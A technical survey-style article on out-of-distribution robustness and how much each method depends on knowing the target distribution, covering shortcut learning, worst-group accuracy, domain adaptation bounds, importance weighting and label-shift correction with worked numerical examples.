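# Out-of-distribution robustness methods that require knowledge of the target distribution

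## Distribution shift, shortcuts and what can be known about a target

Out-of-distribution robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. The new data may come from a different hospital, a new camera, a later year or another population of users. Researchers have proposed many training methods to improve this robustness, but a large share of them work only if someone already has information about the new data, such as a sample of it or the particular misleading pattern that the model should ignore. A method's usefulness outside its own benchmark therefore depends a good deal on what its users can find out about the new data beforehand.

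### Training and target distributions

In supervised learning, a training set consists of n examples (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is its label. A learning algorithm fits a function f that predicts y from x. The examples come from a probability distribution p(x, y), called the training distribution. People then use or test the model on data from the target distribution q(x, y). Classical learning theory assumes that p and q are the same. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines the out-of-distribution problem as one in which q differs from p and is unknown during training. Under this strict definition, any method that uses target knowledge (information about the target distribution that enters the design, training, tuning or selection of a model) solves an easier problem.

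Standard training, usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the f with the lowest average loss on the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. ERM uses any correlation that lowers this average, whether or not the correlation holds in other data.

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on fresh examples from p, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on examples from a target that differs from p. The gap between them can be wide. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model has to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The paper's standard models, trained on patches from three Dutch hospitals, reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from those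 hospitals and 70.3% on patches from another hospital.

Such a drop could come from the shift, or the new hospital's slides could be harder to read. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the shift, rather than harder slides, caused the drop. The size of the gain is uncertain because accuracy varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed (a standard deviation of 6.3 points without the extra slide and 9.8 with it).

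### Three kinds of shift

The first kind is a change in the inputs, p(x), while the right label for any given input stays the same. Researchers usually call this covariate shift. Tissue from a laboratory that uses a paler dye is a case of it: the colours are new, but a tumour is still a tumour. (If the rule that assigns labels to inputs itself changes, as when doctors revise the definition of a diagnosis, the usual name is concept shift.)

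The label frequencies p(y) can also change while each class looks the same. Suppose a model catches 90% of tumours and correctly clears 90% of healthy samples. If half of all samples contain tumour, 90% of its positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 5% of samples contain tumour, only about a third are correct.

The third kind of shift matters most for the methods that need target knowledge. A feature z appears in both distributions, but its relation to the label changes, so p(y | z) differs from q(y | z). In Coloured MNIST, the standard artificial example, handwritten digits are coloured red or green so that colour correlates strongly with the label in the training data, and the correlation is reversed in the test data. The inputs change too, because some combinations of colour and digit become more common, so the three kinds of shift can overlap. The third kind is distinct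 because a rule learned from z gives wrong answers on the target.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned part of this distinction into a measurement. They assumed that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere and divided the remaining features in two. Features that occur in only one of the two distributions produce what they call diversity shift. Features that occur in both, with a changed relation to the label, produce correlation shift, which they define as

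D = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The paper assumes that label frequencies stay the same, because reweighting the examples can remove any changes in them. It estimates that diversity shift dominates Camelyon17 and correlation shift dominates Coloured MNIST. Most of the algorithms compared beat standard training on at most one of the two types of dataset, so a user who does not know which shift to expect cannot easily choose an algorithm.

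### Two shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the target. Researchers also call it a spurious feature or a dataset bias. Its opposite is a core feature, which has the same relation to the label in both the training data and the target. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities work on this problem under different names and seldom cite each other.

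The best-studied shortcut in language comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In MultiNLI (MNLI), a large crowdsourced training set for the task, they counted 2,158 examples that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule about negation and keep the first.

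To find out what models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule and its narrower variants are right for only half of the pairs. They fail, for example, on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

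McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored about 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, the four models mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swapped the subject and object. HANS is somewhat difficult for people too, with crowd workers scoring 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers erred about equally often on entailed and non-entailed pairs, while the models erred almost entirely on non-entailed pairs, as one would expect if they relied on overlap. Other tests had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, which did too little to train the model to use that ability.

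The other shortcut is the tint of stained tissue. Pathologists stain tissue before examining it, and dyes, procedures and scanners differ between laboratories, so the tint of an image indicates where it came from. If one hospital supplies most of the malignant samples in a training set, that hospital's tint predicts malignancy. Delzer and Bender cite networks that "detected" cancer from such staining patterns without using the histological signs.

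Staining is not always a shortcut, though. In Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches within each hospital, so the hospital's tint carries no information about the label. The drop to 70.3% is therefore a failure on unfamiliar inputs. The same dyes can cause a covariate shift in one dataset and a shortcut in another, depending on how the samples were collected, and a method that corrects one may do little for the other.

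Newer and larger models still have this problem. Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images for reuse in many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten and found that their robustness to differences between medical centres varies widely. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a benchmark of images from 34 centres to measure whether the images that a model represents as similar share a tissue type or only a centre. Both that paper and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) try to repair the models by training them further.

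### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A model that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy if few examples contradict the shortcut. The usual remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group, which is the set of examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value. Two labels and two shortcut values make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies.

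In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured both figures for standard training on three datasets. They made one of the datasets, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
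|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These models were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples in every group. They had fitted the rare cases individually, without learning anything from them that applied to new rare cases.

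Accuracy on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy. Someone who knows the groups but not their future proportions therefore has a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds groups, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably, in one case by about 34.7%.

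### Why held-out validation data do not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a random part of their data that they held out of training. A random split preserves the relation between shortcut and label, so a model that relies on the shortcut does as well on the held-out data as the shortcut allows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons in which an object's position correlates with its class. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position both solve the training set and the held-out set. Only images that place the objects differently can distinguish the two rules, and on such images a standard network trained on the data was found to use position.

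If two rules give the same answer on all but a fraction ε of the training distribution, their in-distribution accuracies differ by at most ε. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A model that misclassified all of them and nothing else would still score 98.8% on new data with the same proportions, and few developers would look for a fault in it. On a target where most waterbirds stand on land, the same model would be nearly useless for waterbirds.

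The held-out data does contain evidence of the failure, in the few examples that contradict the shortcut. But to find them, someone has to record the background of each image, and nobody does that without first suspecting that the background is the shortcut. Even then, Delzer and Bender found that a validation set may contain too few of these examples to choose reliably between models.

Validation data from a different source help more, up to a point. Koh and colleagues selected their Camelyon17 models by accuracy on a fourth hospital, where the models scored 84.9%, compared with 70.3% on the fifth hospital, used for testing. Part of this gap arises because the models were selected for their accuracy on the fourth hospital. The rest depends on which hospital is held out for testing, and Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive.

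### Levels of target knowledge

The list below orders what developers can know about a target, roughly from most to least. The order is less strict in the middle, because group labels require developers both to have named a shortcut and to annotate every example. A method may also need more knowledge for tuning than for training. In oracle selection, for example, researchers choose the method's settings by its accuracy on target data.

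1. With labelled target data, a method can train on the target directly, as Koh and colleagues did with their one extra slide.
2. With unlabelled target inputs, it can compare them with the training inputs and reweight the examples or adjust the model's internal representation until the two sets look alike.
3. With the name of the shortcut, it can train a weak "bias-only" model on that feature alone and use the result to correct the main model; for word overlap, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, supplied such a model with features like the percentage of hypothesis words that recur in the premise.
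4. With group labels on the training examples, it can balance the groups or minimise the loss on whichever group currently fares worst.
5. With several training environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions, such as separate hospitals, it can favour relations that hold in all of them, in the hope that they will hold in the next one.
6. With nothing but the training set, it can try to infer the shortcut from the data, for instance from the examples that a first model gets wrong, and it then depends on an assumption about how shortcuts differ from core features.

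## Why the best predictor depends on the target

A rule that predicts well on one target distribution can be wrong on nearly every example from another, and the training data may not show which of the two the rule will be used on. A classification problem with two features is enough to show this.

### The colour-and-shape example

Every input is a coloured shape with one of two equally common labels. Colour and shape each point to one of the labels. Shape is the core feature because it points to the correct label 75% of the time, both in training and in every target. Colour is a shortcut because it points to the correct label 90% of the time in training but with frequency c in the target, where c can be anything from 0 to 1. The two features are independent given the label.

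The colour rule predicts the label that colour indicates, and the shape rule does the same with shape. The reversed colour rule predicts the opposite label to the colour rule.

| Target | Colour rule | Shape rule | Reversed colour rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 10% | colour, as for every c above 0.75 |
| c = 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 50% | shape, as for every c between 0.25 and 0.75 |
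| c = 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 90% | reversed colour, as for every c below 0.25 |

Combining the two features does not improve on the best accuracy in each row. When colour and shape indicate different labels, a combined predictor has to choose between them. In the target, colour is right and shape wrong in a fraction 0.25c of all examples, while shape is right and colour wrong in a fraction 0.75(1 − c). The first fraction is larger exactly when c exceeds 0.75, and the best prediction then always follows colour. The same comparison between shape and reversed colour gives the other threshold, 0.25.

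The example simplifies Coloured MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced. According to *Fishr* (2021), a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape alone cannot do better than 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the examples in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test data. *Fishr* gives 75% as the test accuracy of an ideal model that ignores colour, but the reversed colour rule would score 90% on the same test. The shape rule is ideal only for someone who does not know that colour will reverse, or who also wants the model to work where the reversal does not happen.

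The training data cannot provide that knowledge, because they do not depend on c. A training set in which colour is right 90% of the time is equally probable whether c is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A larger training set gives more precise estimates of the 90% and the 75%, but standard training still picks the colour rule.

The usual guarantees of learning theory do not help either, since they concern fresh data from the training distribution. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that two predictors can fit the training data equally well and have similar guarantees, yet disagree elsewhere. They study language models that work through nested subproblems, such as one arithmetic expression inside another. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model that reads the whole computation can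 learn to copy that result. Such models failed on computations only modestly longer than those in training, while models that read just the current subproblem stayed accurate on much longer ones. Hiding the rest of the text assumes that, in the target distribution, the answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem itself.

### Uncertainty sets

Someone who does not know c can still decide which values of c a model should handle. Researchers call this range of targets an uncertainty set. The best worst-case rule is the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the set.

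If c can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the colour rule's accuracy can fall to 0%, and so can the reversed colour rule's. The shape rule guarantees 75%, and no rule can guarantee more, because at c = 0.5 even the best rule reaches only 75%. If c lies between 0.8 and 0.9, however, the colour rule guarantees 80% and is the best choice.

Choosing the set therefore means making an assumption about the target. Someone who picks the range from 0.8 to 0.9 assumes that colour will stay almost as reliable as it was in training. Someone who picks the range from 0 to 1 assumes nothing about how reliable colour will be, but still assumes that shape will stay 75% reliable whatever happens to colour. If the reliability of shape could also vary from 0 to 1, no rule would guarantee more than 50% accuracy, which a model could match by giving every input the same label.

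Arjovsky and colleagues state the worst-case goal for general problems. They look for the f that minimises

max_{e ∈ E} Rᵉ(f),

where Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss in environment e and E contains all environments, including those that nobody has observed. They allow E to be extremely broad and mention environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. In their worked example, a variable X₁ influences the quantity Y that a model has to predict, and Y in turn influences X₂. In the training environments X₂ is the better predictor. But E includes an environment that fixes X₂ at a million, and environments with still larger values, so any weight on X₂ makes the worst-case loss infinite. Only the rule that uses X₁ alone survives. The result depends on what E leaves fixed, because no environment in it changes the way X₁ influences Y or lets the noise in Y grow without limit.

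Benchmark designers make the same kind of choice. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) tested on Coloured MNIST with ten settings drawn at random from the range 0 to 1 and counted only the worst accuracy. If each setting is a value of c, the lowest of ten draws averages 1/11, so the colour rule would score about 9%. A test with settings drawn from 0.8 to 0.9 would favour the colour rule over the shape rule.

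Training methods protect against different sets of target distributions. Group distributionally robust optimisation, for example, covers new mixtures of the groups in the training data, whereas invariant risk minimisation aims to cover a wider set, including targets where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. In Coloured MNIST, any mixture of the two training environments has a c between 0.8 and 0.9, so a method that protects against only these mixtures still favours predictors that use colour.

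### A bound on target error

A developer may be able to collect inputs from the target without labels. The task of learning for a target from labelled training data and such inputs is called domain adaptation. Its best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the class of rules among which a learner chooses, and let err_p(h) and err_q(h) be the error rates of a rule h on the training distribution p and the target q. Then every h in H satisfies

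err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

The error on the training distribution is easy to estimate from held-out data.

The divergence d(p, q) measures how much the training and target inputs differ in ways that rules in H can detect. Any two rules h and h′ in H disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules. It doesn't depend on labels, so unlabelled inputs from p and q are enough to estimate it. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, and the better it succeeds, the larger the estimate. With m inputs from each distribution, the estimate adds a sampling error to the bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, provided that H has limited capacity.

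The last term, λ, is the lowest value of err_p(h) + err_q(h) that any single rule in H achieves. It is small if some rule works well on both distributions. Computing it requires target labels because it includes the error rate on the target.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d(p, q) higher than in training, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½ d(p, q) plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h\* in training and on the target.

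The colour-and-shape example shows that the bound can be uninformative. Let H contain the colour rule, the shape rule and the reverse of each, and let c be 0.1. Colour and shape point to different labels in 30% of training inputs and 70% of target inputs, so half the divergence is 0.4. The best joint rule is shape, which is wrong 25% of the time on each distribution, so λ is 0.5. For the colour rule, the bound is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the true error is 0.9. For the shape rule, the bound is 1.15 and the true error is 0.25. Both bounds are true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. They also rank the two rules in the wrong order. The divergence and λ are the same for every rule in H, so the bound ranks rules by their training error.

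Colour and shape conflict in 70% of the target inputs, but this is enough to work out c only if we already know that shape is still right 75% of the time. In a second target, where colour is still right 90% of the time and shape only 25%, they also conflict in 70% of the inputs, and the two targets are indistinguishable without labels. But λ is 0.2 on the second target instead of 0.5, and the colour rule is the best of the four there, although it is the worst on the first. Any rule's error rates on the two targets add up to 100%.

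### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

In this pair of targets, the right label for a given input changes. Covariate shift rules out such changes by keeping p(y | x) the same, which offers some hope of recovering guarantees. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) notes that standard Coloured MNIST violates this condition, and builds a version that satisfies it by linking colour to the digit's class instead of to the noisy label. In that version, colour adds no information about the label once a model can recognise the digit.

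*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift is not enough for domain adaptation, even when combined with either one of two further assumptions. The learner receives any finite number of labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs, and must choose between two labels for each input.

One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence together do not guarantee a low error on the target. It applies when the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. For any bound on the divergence, however small, there are a training distribution and a set of target inputs that meet the bound and on which every learner can fail. For each learner, some labelling of the target is consistent with covariate shift but gives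 the learner an error of at least 50%, with probability at least 50%.

The proof uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. Rules that cut the line at a threshold can hardly separate the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds for any labelling of the even points, because no point occurs in both sets. The learner receives the same data whether the even points all have label 0 or all have label 1. Its error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, as with the two coloured targets, so in one of them its error is at least 50%.

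The other theorem assumes both covariate shift and a small λ, and it holds for threshold rules, linear classifiers and other classes with a similar ordering. Some rule is good on both distributions, but the learner cannot identify it. Suppose that training inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1 and all have label 1, except for a short stretch near the right end with label 0. The target inputs lie to the right of this stretch. A rule that always predicts 1 is almost perfect in training, and so is a rule that predicts 1 up to the start of the stretch and 0 from there on. The two rules disagree about every target input. Some training inputs also lie in the target's region and have label 1, but again only at points that do not occur in the target, so either labelling of the target is consistent with covariate shift.

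Covariate shift places little constraint on inputs that occur in only one distribution. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on such separate points, because each missing point can be given a very small probability without changing the outcome. They also note that real inputs are so varied that the same one seldom occurs in both samples. A later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, confirms that under covariate shift such guarantees need either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large samples.

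By the bound above, small divergence and small λ together suffice, and the covariate shift assumption then adds nothing. But estimating λ requires target labels, so a developer without them has to assume that it is small.

### No free lunch without target knowledge

Many robustness methods try to learn a representation that will work on unknown targets. A representation is the vector of internal activations from which a model's last layer makes its prediction. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) proved that, even with unlimited training data, such a representation is not guaranteed to be better than a constant one, which discards the input and leaves the last layer to give the same answer every time.

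The theorem counts errors without weighting them (the 0–1 loss) and makes these assumptions:

- The best prediction for any given input is the same in every distribution, a slightly weaker condition than covariate shift, and every label occurs in every distribution.
- The method chooses the representation from the training distribution alone.
- One label is strictly the most common in training, so the best constant prediction is unique.
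- At least two possible inputs never occur in training.

If the representation beats the constant on some target made up of inputs that never occur in training, it does worse than the constant on infinitely many other targets.

To build a target distribution on which always predicting the most common label beats the learned model, take an unseen input x for which the model predicts a different label. Let x make up a share 1 − δ of the target, with the most common label as its correct label, and let the remaining share δ follow the training distribution. The constant prediction is wrong at most δ of the time. If the model is always wrong on x, it is wrong at least 1 − δ of the time, which is more whenever δ is below one half. This breaks no assumption, because the training data don't determine the label of x.

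This theorem doesn't cover the colour-and-shape example, since its labels are balanced and all four combinations of colour and shape occur in training. A learner fails in that example because the best prediction for an input changes between training and the target. The theorem shows that even when the best prediction for every input stays the same, a learner can still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why methods for unknown targets have not reliably beaten standard training on benchmarks. That goes further than their proof, which shows that bad targets exist but not that they arise in practice. The bad target in the proof consists almost entirely of one adversarially labelled input, so it is a poor model of a realistic target such as data from a new hospital.

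### Assuming a rule that works everywhere

In practice, though, targets usually have something in common with the training data. A tumour in one hospital resembles a tumour in another, and a word that is a noun in a news report is usually a noun in an email. Guarantees become possible again if we assume that some classifier is good on all the distributions. In the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, this assumption makes λ small, so if the divergence is also small, a classifier's error on the target can be only slightly higher than its error on the training distribution. Ruan and colleagues likewise prove that, with the right representation, a predictor trained on one distribution does as well on another as if it had been trained there. The representation has to preserve what is needed to predict the label in every distribution and produce the same range of values in each, and finding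 it requires information about the targets.

The assumption is that a good rule exists, but a learner still has to find it. In the colour-and-shape example, the shape rule has an error of 25% on every target, though nothing in the training data shows that a learner should choose it.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, work out what a learner can achieve in this position. Their motivating example is diagnostic models that large hospitals develop without any data from the rural clinics that later use them. An adversary may choose both the k source distributions, which supply the training data, and the target. They assume only that some rule in H has an error of at most α on every source, and this rule may still fail on the target.

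The learner sets an error limit β, somewhat above α, and discards every rule whose error exceeds β on any source. The remaining rules are all consistent with the evidence, and without further assumptions the learner has no reason to prefer one over another. The guarantee is therefore relative to these rules. On every target, the learner's error exceeds that of the remaining rule that does worst on that target by at most a small ε.

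How useful this is depends on the sources. In the colour-and-shape example, with four rules and an error limit of 30%, the colour and shape rules both remain if colour is right 90% of the time in one source and 80% in another. On a target with c = 0.1, the worse of the two is wrong 90% of the time, so the guarantee is almost useless. A third source in which colour is right only half the time eliminates the colour rule, which no amount of data from the first two sources could do. Only the shape rule then remains, and the guaranteed error falls to 25% plus ε.

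Dwork and colleagues also calculate how many training examples the guarantee requires. For the hardest classes with VC dimension v, and a permitted failure probability δ, the number is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² · k · (v + log(1/δ)).

The factor k appears because a bad rule may exceed the limit on just one source, and only data from that source can reveal this. If the learner accepts rules that exceed the limit on up to a fraction γ of the sources, 1/γ replaces k. With 1,000 hospitals and a tolerance of 1%, the data requirement falls by a factor of ten. The learner no longer needs data from every hospital, because a random selection will reveal any rule that fails on more than 1% of them.

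The saving weakens the guarantee, which now has to cover the worst rule in a larger set. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in nine hospitals and 50% in a tenth. The strict version eliminates the colour rule, but a tolerance of 10% lets it back in, and the guaranteed error on a target with c = 0.1 rises from 25% to 90%. The relaxed version suits developers who believe the tenth hospital is an anomaly, but if it is the only one that reveals a shortcut, they lose their most useful evidence.

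In the worst case, a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the number of source examples needed. That number drops only when the sample reaches roughly (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which is enough to learn without the sources. This is compatible with the large gain that Koh and colleagues obtained from a single extra slide, because real hospitals need not resemble the worst case. When the learner has only a few rules to choose from, like the four in the colour-and-shape example, a few dozen labelled target examples are usually enough to tell c = 0.1 from c = 0.9.

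## Using unlabelled data from the target

A hospital that wants to use a tumour classifier usually has thousands of its own slides, but no pathologist has time to label them for the purpose. Several families of methods use such unlabelled inputs, and all must assume that something stays the same between the training and target distributions.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes a training example count for more if it is more common in the target. The derivation starts from the expected loss on the target and multiplies and divides by the training distribution:

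E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y)/p(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y).

The last expression is an average over training data in which each example has the weight q(x, y)/p(x, y). Under covariate shift, p(y | x) equals q(y | x), so these two factors cancel and the weight becomes

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

the density of the input in the target divided by its density in training. It does not involve labels. A developer then minimises (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is an unbiased estimate of the target loss.

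Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for images. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), most researchers now estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) directly instead of estimating each density and dividing. One way is to mix equal numbers of training and target inputs and train a classifier to output s(x), the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, s(x)/(1 − s(x)) = q(x)/p(x), so an input with s(x) = 0.9 gets a weight of 9.

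The method requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in training. If the classifier can identify every slide's hospital from its tint, s(x) and the weights are close to 0 for all training examples, and none of them can substitute for target examples.

Even with overlap, weighting makes the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ². Suppose 10% of 10,000 training examples belong to a group that makes up 90% of the target. The 1,000 examples from that group each get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other 9,000 each get 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 81,111, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/81,111, or about 1,233, which is 12% of the original sample.

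A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the weights in the example are 3 and 1/3, and the effective sample size rises to 3,600. But the minority then has only half of the total weight, although it makes up 90% of the target. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things developers do not know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated ratio is.

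Weighting can also mislead when covariate shift does not hold. In the colour-and-shape example with c = 0.1, colour and shape conflict in 30% of training inputs and 70% of target inputs, so conflicting examples get a weight of 7/3 and the others 3/7. After weighting, the estimated target accuracy is 81% for the colour rule and 46% for the shape rule, but the true accuracies are 10% and 75%. The weights correct how often colour and shape conflict, but the labels of the conflicting examples still come from the training distribution, where colour is usually right.

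### Correcting for new label frequencies

Covariate shift is often the wrong assumption in medicine. During an epidemic, the proportion of people with the disease, p(y), rises while the distribution of symptoms among people with and without it, p(x | y), stays the same, so the same cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled data with almost any existing classifier, even an inaccurate one.

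Suppose a classifier detects 80% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of negative ones (its specificity). Both figures come from labelled training data and carry over to the target if p(x | y) is unchanged. Let π be the share of positives in the target. If the classifier predicts "positive" for 74% of the target inputs, then

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.74,

and π = (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns examples of each class to every other class, and the equations have a unique solution if that matrix is invertible.

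Dividing by 0.6 enlarges errors. If the measured 74% is off by one point, π is off by 1.7 points. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the divisor would be 0.1, and the same one-point error would move π by ten points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that small errors in the confusion matrix can be enlarged in the same way.

Once π is known, Bayes' rule can correct individual predictions. Suppose half of the training examples are positive and the classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.4, which is odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. The odds of disease before seeing the patient have risen from 1 in training to 9 in the target, so the patient's odds are multiplied by 9. The new odds are 6, and the new probability is 6/7, or about 0.86. Unlike the first step, this one needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 40% of the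 patients with a score of 0.4 are ill. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that many classifiers are overconfident.

The correction does harm if the assumed frequency is wrong. For example, half of the target patients might be ill, as in training, while a new scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious and lowers the specificity to 0.32. The classifier again predicts "positive" for 74% of inputs, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.74, and the equation again gives π = 0.9. Every score above 0.1 then becomes a positive diagnosis, and a score of 0.15 turns into 0.61. The scanner already caused extra false positives, and the correction adds more. The share of positive predictions is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one has occurred.

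### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Weights matter when a model has to trade some errors for others. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. A large neural network can fit every training example, so this trade-off may not arise.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed. The same happened with the language model BERT, but only after more than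 100 passes. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights would still matter when they stopped.

The explanation lies in the loss function. Let z be the margin of a correctly classified example, or how far it lies on the right side of the decision boundary. For large margins, the usual cross-entropy loss is roughly e^(−z). A weight of w turns this into w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)), so a weight of 9 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 9, or about 2.2. Once a network fits all its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins without limit, and a fixed reduction of 2.2 becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) described this process formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

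Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem comes from the loss's exponential tail and can be fixed. If the loss instead falls as 1/z^α, where z is the margin, a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), and this proportional change does not fade as margins grow. In their experiments, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. But their theory covers only linear classifiers, and in the case they analyse they recommend cubing the usual weights, which loses the unbiased estimate that justified importance weighting.

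Another response is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10. Standard training separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, the network learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, and its progress was balanced by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so the benefit depends on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton also restored part of the effect of weighting with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. With either method, the strength of the correction depends on a setting with no obvious connection to the target, and a developer would need target labels to check it.

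### Aligning training and target representations

A method can change the representation until training and target inputs look alike, instead of reweighting examples. This is meant to lower two terms of the domain adaptation bound, the training error and the divergence.

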